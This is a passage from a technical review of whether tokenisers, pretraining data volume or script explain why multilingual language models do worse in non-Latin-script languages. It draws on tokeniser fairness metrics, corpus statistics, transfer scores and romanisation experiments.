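The first factor, the number of bytes a text needs relative to its English equivalent, depends on UTF-8 and on how many characters the language uses to say the same thing. The second, the number of bytes per English token relative to the other language, depends on the tokeniser's vocabulary. Arnett and colleagues cite a first factor of 3.94 for Shan. Dividing GPT-2's premium of 19.09 by 3.94 gives a second factor of about 4.8, roughly what one would expect if GPT-2 packed nearly five bytes into an average English token and only one into a Shan token. BPE had apparently done almost nothing to compress Shan text. In GPT-4o the second factor is about 2.

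Some of this inequality would remain even if every language had the same amount of text. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* that ChatGPT's tokeniser used up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for Latin-script ones. To find out whether unequal data was the reason, they trained new tokenisers on parallel text, so that the content was the same in every language. They included one language per script and tried vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 entries. Latin and Hangul, the Korean script, did fairly well even with small vocabularies, but most other scripts did not, and no vocabulary size made the token counts equal.

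This rules out unequal data as the only cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of script. Each script is represented by one language, so an apparent effect of Latin versus Telugu letters could equally come from differences between the two languages' words.

Arnett and colleagues trained separate tokenisers for 97 languages, using 300 megabytes of text per language. They built about 7,000 in all, varying the vocabulary size and method. Even with the same vocabulary size, the languages differed widely in how many tokens they needed. For seven of the worst-affected languages, training on translations of English text changed the token count by only about 1%.

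Giving each language its own vocabulary size, chosen to reach a common token count, helped much more. So did letting tokens run across spaces, which allows a frequent phrase to become one token. Languages use different numbers of spaces for the same content, so a rule against crossing them limits some languages more than others. The remaining differences were related to the length of the text in each language and the number of bytes each character takes. Treating languages equally in a tokeniser therefore doesn't produce equal results, and a fair shared vocabulary would have to give some languages more entries than others.

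Removing the learned vocabulary doesn't produce equality either. A byte-level model, such as Google's ByT5, reads text one byte at a time, so only the first factor in the formula remains, and that factor is still 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan. Some newer models group bytes into longer units as they read, but Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) note in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* that nobody has yet studied whether these models are fairer across languages.

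### Designing for equal cost

A premium compares one language with English. To score a whole tokeniser, Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

G = Σ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here cᵢ is the average number of tokens a sentence needs in language i, n is the number of languages, μ is the mean of the cᵢ, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of languages. If the same sentence takes 30 tokens in two languages and 60 in a third, the mean is 40 and the differences add up to 120, so G = 120 / (2 × 9 × 40) ≈ 0.17. G is 0 whenever the token counts are equal, even if they are high, as with three languages at 60 tokens each. The measure also doesn't account for how many people speak each language.

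Foroutan and colleagues changed BPE to make compression more equal across languages. Before each merge, their version finds the language with the worst compression on a set of parallel sentences and merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. In the ten-word sample above, if each word counts as the same amount of content, it would use all four merges on Hindi. भाषा would fall from twelve tokens to four, while the English words would stay split into single letters, at about 3.2 tokens each. That is much more equal, but the whole sample would take 33 tokens instead of 17.

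With a realistic vocabulary, this trade-off almost disappears. For 30 languages and 128,000 entries, the Gini score fell from 0.064 to 0.007, while overall compression stayed the same. These scores mean that two languages picked at random differed by about 13% of the average token count under ordinary BPE and by about 1.4% under the new version. Foroutan and colleagues also built a milder hybrid, which uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges and scored 0.015.

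### How fragmentation could cause forgetting

The number of tokens a language needs matters to anyone who pays by the token, but it would explain forgetting only if splitting words into pieces also makes the language easier for a model to forget. This could happen in several ways.

A language that the tokeniser splits into small fragments has few meaningful tokens in common with others, so training on Spanish may do little to refresh a model's Hindi. Researchers have measured how shared tokens affect transfer but not how they affect forgetting, which they could reduce or increase. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained an English model further, training on Hausa, which was in Latin script, damaged its English more than training on Amharic did, possibly because Hausa uses many of the same tokens as English. A fairer tokeniser wouldn't necessarily create shared tokens. It could give equivalent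 Hindi and English texts equal token counts and still use entirely different tokens for the name Zelda in each script.

Weakly learned tokens may also be easier to disturb, though whether a model forgets them faster is untested. A model learns a token's meaning from the contexts it appears in. Fragments such as E0 A4 appear constantly but carry almost no meaning. Whole-word tokens carry more meaning but are rarer, so a model with little text in a language may never learn them properly. There is evidence that the vocabulary affects how well a model learns a string. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues (2025) in which giving a string its own token, instead of splitting it in two, raised the probability the model assigned to it by up to 17 times.

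Long sequences could magnify small losses when a model generates text. Suppose further training lowers the chance of producing each token correctly from 99% to 97%. Accuracy on a one-token word falls by two percentage points, while accuracy on an eight-token word falls from about 92% (0.99⁸) to 78% (0.97⁸). This calculation treats all tokens as equally hard, although the last byte of a letter is often easy to guess. It also applies only to text generation, so it can't explain why mBERT lost more of its ability to identify the intent of Thai requests.

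Long token sequences can lower performance without any forgetting, as Ahia and colleagues showed in 2023. Worked examples in the prompt improved ChatGPT's results in most languages, but the model could take only 4,096 tokens at a time. For most of the Telugu and Amharic news articles in one summarisation test, the prompt had no room for even one example. This limit matters less now, because GPT-4o could already take 128,000 tokens in 2024.

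### Whether fairer tokenisers make better models

There is older evidence that the choice of tokeniser affects performance. Meister reports that Rust and colleagues (2021) replaced a multilingual tokeniser with one made for a single language, which improved results in nearly all tasks and languages. The effect was about as large as that of a language's share of the pretraining data.

The largest controlled test gives a more complicated answer. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers, changing only the tokeniser in the main comparison. They measured bits per byte, the average amount of information a model still needs to predict the next byte of a text. Lower is better, and the measure doesn't depend on token length.

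Leaving a language out of the tokeniser's training sample made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases. The penalty was largest for Chinese, at 0.264 bits per byte, followed by Korean at 0.088. Extending the sample from six high-resource languages to all 31 improved the model in 30 of them and made no measurable difference in English.

The choice of tokeniser mattered more for languages with less text in the model's own training data. The correlation between a language's share of that data and the spread of its scores across tokenisers was −0.52. Russian was among the least affected languages despite its Cyrillic script, which suggests that the amount of text matters more than the script. But script and amount of text are too closely linked in this set of languages to separate their effects properly.

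Meister and colleagues found that low-resource languages did worse when given more room in the vocabulary. They built five tokenisers that gave every language except English the same weight in the training sample. With all five, the 15 languages that had previously had the smallest weights did worse on average. They then built a tokeniser that gave the largest shares to the languages with the least text. Tamil received the largest share and worsened the most, by 0.267 bits per byte. They suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn its many new tokens. Consistent with this, Tamil worsened by only 0.14 bits per byte when the model trained on a larger body of text without repeating any of it.

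*MoTo* seems to show the opposite. Altıntaş and Raffel trained a tokeniser for each of 21 languages, each with 8,000 entries, and merged them into one vocabulary of about 120,000. The language of each text determines which tokeniser splits it. Their model did better than an otherwise identical one with Llama 3's tokeniser in 18 of the 21 languages, and did about as well in English, even with only 8,000 English entries. The largest gains were in Persian, Chinese and Japanese, and in Turkish and Vietnamese, which use Latin script.

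The two results are compatible. Llama 3's tokeniser wasn't made for the mix of languages in the *MoTo* experiment, whereas Meister and colleagues started from a tokeniser that already matched their model's training data. Ordinary shared tokenisers trained on the right mix also beat Llama's in most of the *MoTo* languages. The *MoTo* models had much more text to learn their tokens from, about three billion tokens for the average non-English language. Meister and colleagues trained each of their main models on 9.2 billion tokens in total, including English, mathematics and code.

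Part of the gain in *MoTo* may come from training on more text. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with better compression could cover more text. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for the amount of text each model had seen, the link between compression and quality was significant under only one of four methods. Altıntaş and Raffel also ran each setting only once.

In a smaller test in *MoTo*, models had to add numbers written out as words. The problems were the same in all 21 languages, so the content did not differ between them. The combined tokeniser did best on average with only 1,999 entries, ahead of a shared one with 42,000. The shared tokenisers did badly in seven languages, including Hungarian and Italian, which run number words together. Sharing a vocabulary can evidently harm Latin-script languages too.

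Foroutan and colleagues found no clear benefit from more equal token counts. They trained models with three billion weights and tested them on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. With the hybrid tokeniser, scores rose in 14 languages, fell in six and stayed the same in two, mostly within the margins of error. The ten Latin-script languages gained 0.65 points on average, while the other twelve lost 0.14, largely because of a fall in Persian. If fragmentation were holding back the non-Latin languages, they should have gained most. These differences are too small to count as a reversal, and many scores were close to chance. The test didn't include the fairest version of the tokeniser. Ordinary BPE also gave these languages fairly equal token counts to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about a language like Shan.

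Altıntaş and Raffel cite a study by Abagyan and colleagues (2025), which found that a single tokeniser trained on many languages can make a model easier to adapt to those languages later. This could reduce forgetting indirectly, since a model that needs less training to learn a new language has less opportunity to forget the old ones.

Broad coverage may be a handicap until that later training happens. Meister and colleagues also trained tokenisers on a much wider range of languages than their models would see. On 183 languages outside the models' training data, the models with these tokenisers did worse than their counterparts in all four comparisons, by 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte. This is probably because the tokenisers produced whole-word tokens that the models had never learned, instead of fragments that would at least have been familiar.

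Meister and colleagues have released their models, as have Altıntaş and Raffel, so testing retention directly would now take fairly little effort. Researchers could train several of these models further on one new language and compare how much each loses in Hindi, Thai or Spanish.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

Developers who want to support Amharic in an existing model can't easily replace its tokeniser, because the model has learned a separate set of numbers for each token. They can add new tokens instead. In Llama 3.2 1B, each new token needs 2,048 numbers, so adding 10,000 tokens adds more than 20 million untrained numbers.

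To learn the new tokens, the model needs further training on Amharic, which can worsen forgetting. At first, the new tokens give the rest of the network inputs it wasn't trained on. If the other weights can change, training will adjust them to suit the new tokens, even though every other language depends on those weights too. The more new tokens there are, the more training they need, and Liu and Niehues found that forgetting in translation models increased with the amount of training data. New tokens also compete with old ones when the model generates text. The model divides its probability between a new token and the fragments it used before, so an unrelated token may become the most likely choice, a problem Churchill and Skiena call "vote-splitting".

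The essay *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream* makes the related argument that a vocabulary made for one language pulls the model away from the shared representations that allow transfer between languages, because training has never connected the new tokens to the rest of what the model has learned. This is plausible, but measuring the effect would require comparing transfer before and after the vocabulary change.

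Churchill and Skiena avoid forgetting by not training the model. They freeze Llama 3.2 1B and add one token for each character that the model previously received as several fragments. The numbers representing each new token must be derived from the model's existing ones. Taking the mean of the fragments' numbers was the simplest method and did best on average. In 12 languages, they compared the model's final internal state for a sentence before and after the change, using a score where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The average was 0.81, with Traditional Chinese at 0.98, Hindi at 0.87, Shan at 0.76 and Amharic at 0.62.

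The method shortens tokenised text in these languages and leaves every original weight unchanged. Its effect on quality is unknown because the experiment did not test the model on any tasks. Churchill and Skiena warn that the similarity score means little in isolation, since a model that treated all sentences alike would score a perfect 1. The change also disturbed the model most in the languages that most need shorter text.

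### Languages that don't fit

If the tokeniser is the cause, the languages that suffer should be those whose text it splits into many tokens, and these can include languages in Latin script. GPT-2's token premium was higher for Vietnamese than for Chinese. Accented Vietnamese letters such as *ế* take three bytes each, as do Devanagari characters and the Yoruba letters *ẹ* and *ọ*, and a separate tone mark on a Yoruba letter adds two more. If Vietnamese and Yoruba lose as much as Hindi under a tokeniser that fragments all three, the tokeniser is a more likely cause than script. If they lose as little as Spanish, script is more likely. A study of forgetting could check this by reporting each language's token premium beside its losses.

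Chinese and Japanese did worst in the 52-language experiment by Khelli and colleagues, even though multilingual tokenisers handle Chinese compactly, with a premium of 1.42 in mBERT's tokeniser and 1.05 in that of Meta's translation model M2M-100. This is weak evidence against the tokeniser explanation, because the dataset's spaces between characters may have broken Chinese into unusually small pieces, and the measure didn't track the loss of Chinese itself.

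The effect of the training method is a more serious problem for this explanation. When Owodunni and Kumar added Galician or Swahili to Llama 3.1, the extra losses in Hindi and Thai mostly disappeared if they trained adapters instead of all the weights. The tokeniser, with its premium of more than 2.5 for Hindi, was the same both times. Fragmentation may make a language more vulnerable to heavy retraining, but it led to little extra loss when the training was gentler.

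## The case that pretraining data are the cause

A model trained on 500 billion words of Russian and one billion words of Gujarati will probably be worse at Gujarati. It may also forget Gujarati sooner in later training, because it learned the language less thoroughly. On this view, script appears to matter only because most languages with plenty of text use Latin letters. In FineWeb2, a large open corpus, 18 of the 29 non-English languages with more than ten billion words use Latin letters.

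There is good evidence that having little pretraining text in a language makes a model worse at it, but it is much less clear that this also makes the model forget the language faster.

### Text and speakers

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. English usually makes up nearly half of the pages added each month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

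Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built FineWeb2, a corpus covering 1,868 language-script pairs, by filtering 96 Common Crawl snapshots. It excludes English, which has its own corpus.

| Language | Script | Words (billions) | Size on disk (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Cyrillic | 588.6 | 5,820 |
| Mandarin Chinese | Chinese characters | 543.5 | 2,420 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 331.1 | 1,500 |
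| German | Latin | 262.3 | 1,510 |
| Turkish | Latin | 41.9 | 285 |
| Danish | Latin | 28.1 | 151 |
| Thai | Thai | 24.7 | 279 |
| Greek | Greek | 22.8 | 222 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 11.2 | 121 |
| Icelandic | Latin | 1.7 | 10 |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | 0.93 | 12 |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.57 | 3 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.24 | 2 |

Disk size overstates the amount of text in scripts that need more bytes per character. The Thai and Turkish data take up about the same space, but the Turkish data contain 1.7 times as many words. Word counts are more reliable, although for Chinese, Japanese and Thai they depend on software that estimates where words begin and end.

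Among the 80 largest entries, Latin script accounts for about 48% of the words, Chinese and Japanese together for 26%, Cyrillic for 19% and Arabic script for 2%. Non-Latin languages as a group therefore have plenty of text, but particular scripts are short of it. Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Marathi, Malayalam, Gujarati, Telugu, Kannada, Punjabi and Sinhala have roughly a billion native speakers between them but only 27.1 billion words in total, fewer than Danish, which has about six million speakers.

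Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* compares languages' shares of the pages in a 2026 crawl with their numbers of native speakers. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers and 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic has about 35 million and 0.0046%. The 1.7 billion in the title is a rough estimate, because the report, which was generated automatically, has sourced speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages it lists. Combining its speaker figures with the table above gives about 14 words of text per Gujarati speaker and 7 per Amharic speaker, compared with more than 4,000 for Icelandic and Danish.

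Such shares describe what the crawler collected, not everything people have written online. *M-GATE* (2026) warns that Common Crawl favours Latin script and probably undercounts languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya. The balance of languages also differs between corpora built from the same crawl. FineWeb2 has more than twice as many words in Chinese as in French, while MADLAD-400, another open corpus, has 125 billion tokens of Chinese and 363 billion of French.

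### Evening out the shares

Developers rarely train on languages in proportion to their text. They often raise each language's share to a power α between 0 and 1, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α

Here nᵢ is the amount of text in language i, and pᵢ is that language's share of training. The shares are proportional to the amount of text when α = 1 and equal when α = 0.

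If one language has 300 GB of data and another has 1 GB, sampling in proportion to size gives the smaller one 0.3% of training. Raising each amount to the power α = 0.3 turns 300 into about 5.5 and leaves 1 unchanged, so the smaller language gets 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

The extra share is repeated text. If the model trains on 301 GB in all, it goes through the small corpus about 46 times but covers only 85% of the large one. It learns less from each repeat and may start memorising particular sentences instead of learning the language.

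Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, include this cost in formulas that they fitted to 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. Let U be the amount of unique text and D the amount the model reads, repeats included. Once D exceeds U, the text is worth only

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With an invented λ of 0.1, reading 1 GB 46 times is worth 10.9 GB of fresh text, and no number of passes can make it worth more than 11 GB. In their runs, models trained on Hindi and Swahili showed diminishing returns after many passes.

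For their multilingual models, Longpre and colleagues used UniMax, a method that spreads training evenly across languages but limits how often a small corpus repeats. English got 5% of the training tokens, and about fifty languages, including German, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Tamil, got 1.42% each. Languages with too little text to fill an equal share got less, with Swahili at 0.72%, Amharic at 0.15% and Yoruba at 0.06%. For every trillion training tokens, that is 50 billion for English and about 600 million for Yoruba.

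### Competition for capacity

When developers add languages to a model of fixed size, its performance in each eventually falls, as it did for XLM-R. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues estimated its size by training models on evenly sampled sets of 4 to 50 languages. They fitted the formula

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^−0.04 / D^b

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and L∞ is the part that no amount of training removes. K is the number of languages, N the number of weights, and D the amount of text in the language being tested. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

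Going from one language to 50 multiplies the middle term by 50^0.11, or about 1.5, because the languages have to share the model's weights. It multiplies the last term by about 0.86, because text in other languages partly substitutes for text in the language itself. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation.

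This mild curse of multilinguality affects every language in an evenly sampled set, so it can't by itself explain why a model would lose more Hindi than Spanish. It could contribute to the difference if a language with few examples has little influence on how training allocates the model's weights.

### The smallest languages in mBERT

Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, tested whether small languages suffer from this competition or from a lack of text. They trained mBERT to find names in 99 languages and compared it with an older system that didn't use BERT. In the 30% of languages with the smallest Wikipedias, mBERT generally did worse than the older system, even though its developers had given small languages extra weight. The four smallest (Yoruba, Sicilian, Piedmontese and Ido) all use Latin script, and mBERT averaged an F1 of 82.2 in them,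 against 93.1 for the older system.

Wu and Dredze then trained separate models for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba. Each model's weights served only one language, but these models still did worse than mBERT in almost every test. The best Mongolian model reached 58.9, compared with mBERT's 64.7. Training the Afrikaans model on Dutch text as well raised its score from 90.9 to 91.9. Small languages evidently gained from sharing a model, and Wu and Dredze conclude that these languages had too little text, or that BERT needs too much.

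They had less success in separating the effect of pretraining text from that of labelled data. Languages with larger Wikipedias had higher scores, but the relationship reversed once the analysis accounted for the number of labelled examples. The labelled examples also came from Wikipedia, so their number rose with the amount of pretraining text.

Their published scores also allow a comparison by script among languages with Wikipedias of similar size. Each cell gives mBERT's average F1, then the older system's.

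| Wikipedia size | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 22–44 MB | 85.2 / 87.1 (10 languages) | 68.7 / 78.9 (9 languages) |
| 44–88 MB | 90.0 / 91.5 (8) | 77.3 / 81.0 (4) |
| 88–177 MB | 92.9 / 86.5 (6) | 89.7 / 86.6 (9) |
| 177–354 MB | 92.3 / 89.0 (10) | 89.4 / 76.2 (5) |

If the amount of text alone determined the scores, the two columns should match. In the smallest group, mBERT scores more than 16 points lower in non-Latin scripts than in Latin script. About half of that gap also appears with the older system, so the test was probably harder in those languages or had fewer labelled examples. The rest of the gap appears only with mBERT.

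With more text, the gap shrinks to about three points. In the largest group, it comes entirely from Thai, since Belarusian, Bulgarian, Greek and Armenian average 93.3, slightly above the Latin-script languages. Script may matter most when text is scarce, because a model then depends on what it learns from other languages. Aragonese, Bavarian and Luxembourgish, all in the smallest group, share a script with related languages that have much more text, such as Spanish and German. Gujarati also has relatives with much more text, but none of them uses its script.

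Some of these groups are very small, and file size is only a rough measure of the amount of text. But the gap between Greek and Thai is hard to attribute to the amount of data. Their Wikipedias fall in the same size band, and neither language uses Latin letters, but mBERT scored 92.0 in Greek and 74.0 in Thai. The older system also did badly in Thai, so the lack of spaces between Thai words is a more likely reason for the low score than either script or data.

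### Script and family in ATLAS

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much training on one language helps another. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a target language, and a second on equal parts of that language and a partner. They then counted the tokens the second model needed to predict the target language equally well:

transfer score = (2d − t) / d

Here d is the 42 billion tokens, and t is the number of tokens the two-language model needs. A score of 0 means the model needs 84 billion, half of them in the target language, so the partner language neither helped nor hurt. A positive score means the partner language helped.

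On average, a second language slowed learning, but less so if it used the same script. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Those scores correspond to about 94 billion and 100 billion tokens, but the conversion is inexact because the published scores are normalised. A shared language family also helped, though less than a shared script. The languages that helped each other most, such as French and Spanish, nearly always shared both.

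This is the broadest evidence that script matters more than relatedness, but it doesn't rule out pretraining data as the cause. The team measured fewer than 100 of the 1,444 pairs directly, using ten languages, six of them in Latin script. It predicted the rest from another experiment, in which a model already trained on 420 languages was trained further on just one. The predictions were fairly accurate for the pairs the team had measured, but none of those pairs included a language with very little text.

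The second experiment also repeats text more often for small languages. The further training lasted at least 30,000 steps, or roughly 126 billion tokens. That is less than a fifth of the Russian text in MADLAD-400, but about 16 passes through the Hindi text, and more for smaller languages. So much repetition could damage a model's other languages whatever the script. Urdu and Pashto, for example, which both use Arabic script and have little text, had strongly negative scores with every other language. Longpre and colleagues don't adjust the script comparison for the amount of unique text, which may explain part of the difference between −0.23 and −0.39.

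### What the text contains

Word counts don't measure whether the text is useful, or even in the right language. In FineWeb2, 70% of the language and script combinations get more than half of their documents from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn grammar from scripture, but it will get few examples of how people use the language in everyday life.

Small corpora also contain text in other languages, because language identification software sometimes mistakes a widely used language for a rarer relative. There is so much more text in the larger language that even a low error rate can leave the rarer language's corpus with more misidentified text than real text. Penedo and colleagues found that misidentified text sometimes made up more than 90% of a corpus, and they added a filter to remove it. Some probably remains, since FineWeb2 lists 506 million words of Middle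 High German, a medieval language, which is nearly as many as it lists for Swahili.

A distinctive script may make a page's language easier to identify, since software is unlikely to mistake Georgian for German. But other filters work less well for scripts without spaces. Developers often discard pages based on the length or repetition of words, which requires software that can find where each word begins and ends. For languages without such software, Penedo and colleagues used a tool made for a related language.

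Cleaning the training data can improve a model without more training. In runs of 350 billion tokens each, removing duplicates, filtering, and then repeating the better documents raised the average test score from 20.3 to 24.3 in Chinese and from 18.2 to 22.1 in Turkish. Guessing would score 0. Comparisons that match languages only by data volume can therefore leave a large difference in data quality uncontrolled.

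The kind of text also affects transfer. Stap used sentences available in more than one language to train translation models to represent different languages more similarly, which substantially improved translation for low-resource languages.

### From scarce text to forgetting

A model trained on little text in a language may favor the right answers in that language by only a small margin. Suppose a model scores each possible verb ending and picks the highest. If it was pretrained on much more Spanish than Gujarati, the right Spanish ending might lead its nearest rival by 5 points and the right Gujarati ending by only 1. If later training on another language cuts both leads by 2 points, the model still gets the Spanish verb right but now gets the Gujarati one wrong, even though the scores shifted equally in both languages.

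Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family*, propose studying such effects in Azerbaijani, Kazakh, Uzbek, Turkmen and Gagauz, which have similar grammar but very different amounts of text. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

The forgetting experiments described so far, including the six-language study by M'hamdi and colleagues, test this idea only indirectly because they didn't vary how much text a model had seen in a language while keeping its script the same. Wu and Dredze measured the German, French and Spanish Wikipedias at between 2.8 and 5.7 GB each, Thai's at between 177 and 354 MB, and Hindi's at between 88 and 177 MB. If having less pretraining data causes more forgetting, mBERT should have forgotten Hindi and Thai most in the six-language study, and it did. Hindi should also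 have fared worse than Thai, but Thai lost nearly twice as many points on intents.

Longpre and colleagues have already done training runs that could provide a better test. They trained multilingual models on about 14 billion tokens each of German, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Tamil, then trained the models further on one language at a time and recorded the loss in 48 languages. If Hindi and Tamil deteriorated more than German after equal exposure, the number of tokens couldn't be the reason, although repetition still might be, since the initial training made nearly two passes through the Hindi text. The team used these measurements to estimate transfer and didn't report forgetting by script.

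### Where quantity falls short

Chinese and Japanese did worst in the 52-language experiment, and quantisation also harmed Japanese. Whatever the flaws of the first result, a shortage of text is not a plausible explanation for either result, because Chinese and Japanese have the second and third largest amounts of text in FineWeb2.

The amount of training data in a language should also affect how well a model reads that language. Yet the script effect on factual recall remained after Bandarkar and colleagues accounted for reading ability. A defender of the data explanation could reply that reading scores measure general command of a language, while recalling a fact depends on how often that fact appeared in the language's training data. A model could read Hindi well without having seen any mention of a small German museum in Hindi.

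Russian poses a similar problem. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports a score about 10 points lower in Russian than in English on a mathematics test, although Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl. But a language's share of the web can differ from its share of a particular model's training data, which developers often keep secret. The paper estimates each language's share of the training data by having each model generate 100,000 texts and counting how many are in each language.

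Writing a number in different digits changes the script while keeping grammar and meaning the same. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tests models on numbers written in different sets of digits and estimates how common each set is in four training corpora, using 500,000 documents from each. This removes many differences between languages, but unfamiliar digits are also rare, so script and frequency in the training data still vary together.

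A clean test would vary script and the amount of pretraining data separately. Uzbek would suit this test because FineWeb2 has 687 million words of it in Latin script and 545 million in Cyrillic. Researchers could train four otherwise identical models, one for each combination of script and amount of Uzbek text (50 million or 500 million words). They would need to match the topics and quality of the text, the number of passes through it, and the number of tokens per sentence. They would also need to include comparable related languages in each script, such as Turkish in Latin and Kazakh in Cyrillic.

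Each model would then train on the same amount of text in a language that uses neither script, such as Thai, while the researchers tracked its loss in Uzbek. If scarce data cause forgetting, the two models with 50 million words should forget more, whichever script they learned. If script is the cause, the Cyrillic models should forget more at both sizes. If the Cyrillic model forgets more only at 50 million words, that would suggest, as mBERT's scores do, that script matters mainly when there is little text.

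## What happens when every language is written in the same script

Romanisation, or rewriting text in Latin letters, allows a nearly direct test of the three explanations. Researchers train one model on the original text and another on the romanised version, which keeps the same languages and content.

If differences in script cause the gap between languages, romanising should close much of it, especially for a language whose close relatives use another script. Most of the gap should remain if the cause is a shortage of pretraining text, because romanising a Gujarati corpus doesn't add any text to it. Romanising should also help if the tokeniser is the cause, since romanised text often splits into fewer, longer tokens. An improvement after romanising therefore doesn't show whether the script or the tokeniser was responsible unless the experiment includes a further control.

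### Two older results that seem to conflict

Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning*, tested mBERT on 15 languages missing from its pretraining and compared it with older systems that don't use a pretrained language model. In Faroese and Swiss German, mBERT beat the older systems without further training on raw text. In Maltese and Wolof, it beat them only after that training. In Uyghur, Sindhi and Sorani Kurdish, it did worse even with the training. For example, its F1 for finding names in Uyghur rose from 24.3 to 34.6, but the older system scored 53.8.

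These three languages are usually written in Arabic-based scripts. mBERT's training data included Arabic script, but its text in Turkish, which is related to Uyghur, was in Latin script. Converting the difficult languages to a script the model handled better, usually Latin, raised their scores above those of the older systems.

Converting a language to Latin script sometimes makes a model perform worse on it. Mingrelian uses the Georgian script, which makes up only about 1% of mBERT's vocabulary, but mBERT handled it well because it had learned Georgian, a close relative. *Scripts Through Time*, a survey of this research by Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026), reports that romanising Mingrelian made the results worse because the text no longer shared a script with Georgian.

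*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) found that transfer doesn't require shared letters. The researchers created "Fake-English" by adding a large constant to the code point of every character in English Wikipedia, so that it had no characters in common with any other language. A BERT model trained on Fake-English and a second language still transferred between the two, and removing the shared tokens reduced performance very little.

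The two results are compatible because the models had seen very different amounts of text. The Fake-English model had a large corpus in its invented letters, so it could learn what each token meant from context. mBERT started with no Uyghur, so it had to rely on tokens it had learned from other languages. Shared letters may therefore matter most when a model has seen little of a language. Such differences may also explain why findings conflict across the wider literature. The review *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) lists three studies in which transfer rose with shared vocabulary and four that didn't support such a link.

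### Shared letters without shared words

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, added a control that separates shared letters from shared words. They trained 16 encoders from scratch, using four groups of eight languages and four ways of writing each group: native script, Latin letters, the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) and a cipher. The cipher shifts every letter of the romanised text along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, which differs between languages. With a shift of four, *apple* becomes *ettpi*. The ciphered languages all use the same letters, but related words no longer look alike.

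The table shows scores in languages that were missing from pretraining, averaged over the four groups.

| Task | Native script | Cipher | IPA | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 67.5 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Marking parts of speech | 79.1 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 57.6 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.3 |

The cipher alone produced about two thirds to nine tenths of the gain from romanising. Its spellings were meaningless, but they used familiar letters, so unrecognised characters no longer became "unknown" tokens. Most of the benefit here therefore came from the vocabulary covering more of the text, which favours the tokeniser explanation. The benefit may be smaller in recent models, because most use byte-based tokenisers that don't need unknown tokens.

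Jung and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to longer shared tokens. Languages tended to score better when they shared longer tokens with the pretraining languages and worse when they shared many short ones, perhaps because a longer string is more likely to have a similar meaning in both languages. The number of tokens per word correlated only weakly with performance (−0.16), so using fewer tokens per word doesn't explain much of the improvement.

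Romanising made little difference in languages the models had already seen. The average score for finding names was 80.3 in native script and 80.9 in Latin letters.

### Generative models trained on romanised text

*One Form to Transfer Them All* tests romanisation in generative models with 467 million to 1.03 billion weights. The researchers used four pairs of languages: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. They trained each model on the same 21.7 billion words, written in native script, Latin letters or IPA. The romanised models did better than the native-script models and used less computation, since the text came to 50 billion tokens in native script and 33 billion in the other two forms.

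After fine-tuning on labelled examples in all eight languages, the largest romanised model averaged 84.9 on *MASSIVE* intents, compared with 82.9 for the native-script model. On XNLI and its Indian-language counterpart, the romanised model averaged 81.6, compared with 79.7 for the native-script model.

But these gains didn't narrow the gap between scripts. On XNLI, the three Latin-script languages led the other five by an average of 7.9 points whether or not the text was romanised. On MASSIVE, romanising increased their lead from 0.2 points to 1.5. English gained more than two points on both tests, even though romanising leaves English text unchanged. Perhaps rewriting the other languages freed entries in the shared vocabulary, which would help every language.

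The gains also didn't track how much vocabulary the languages shared. The researchers measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to frequent tokens. Romanising raised the overlap between Tamil and Malayalam from 0.004 to 0.195, but their *MASSIVE* scores rose by only 0.2 points on average. The overlap between English and Spanish hardly changed, yet their scores rose by 3.1 points. The researchers conclude that shared vocabulary is only one of several routes for transfer.

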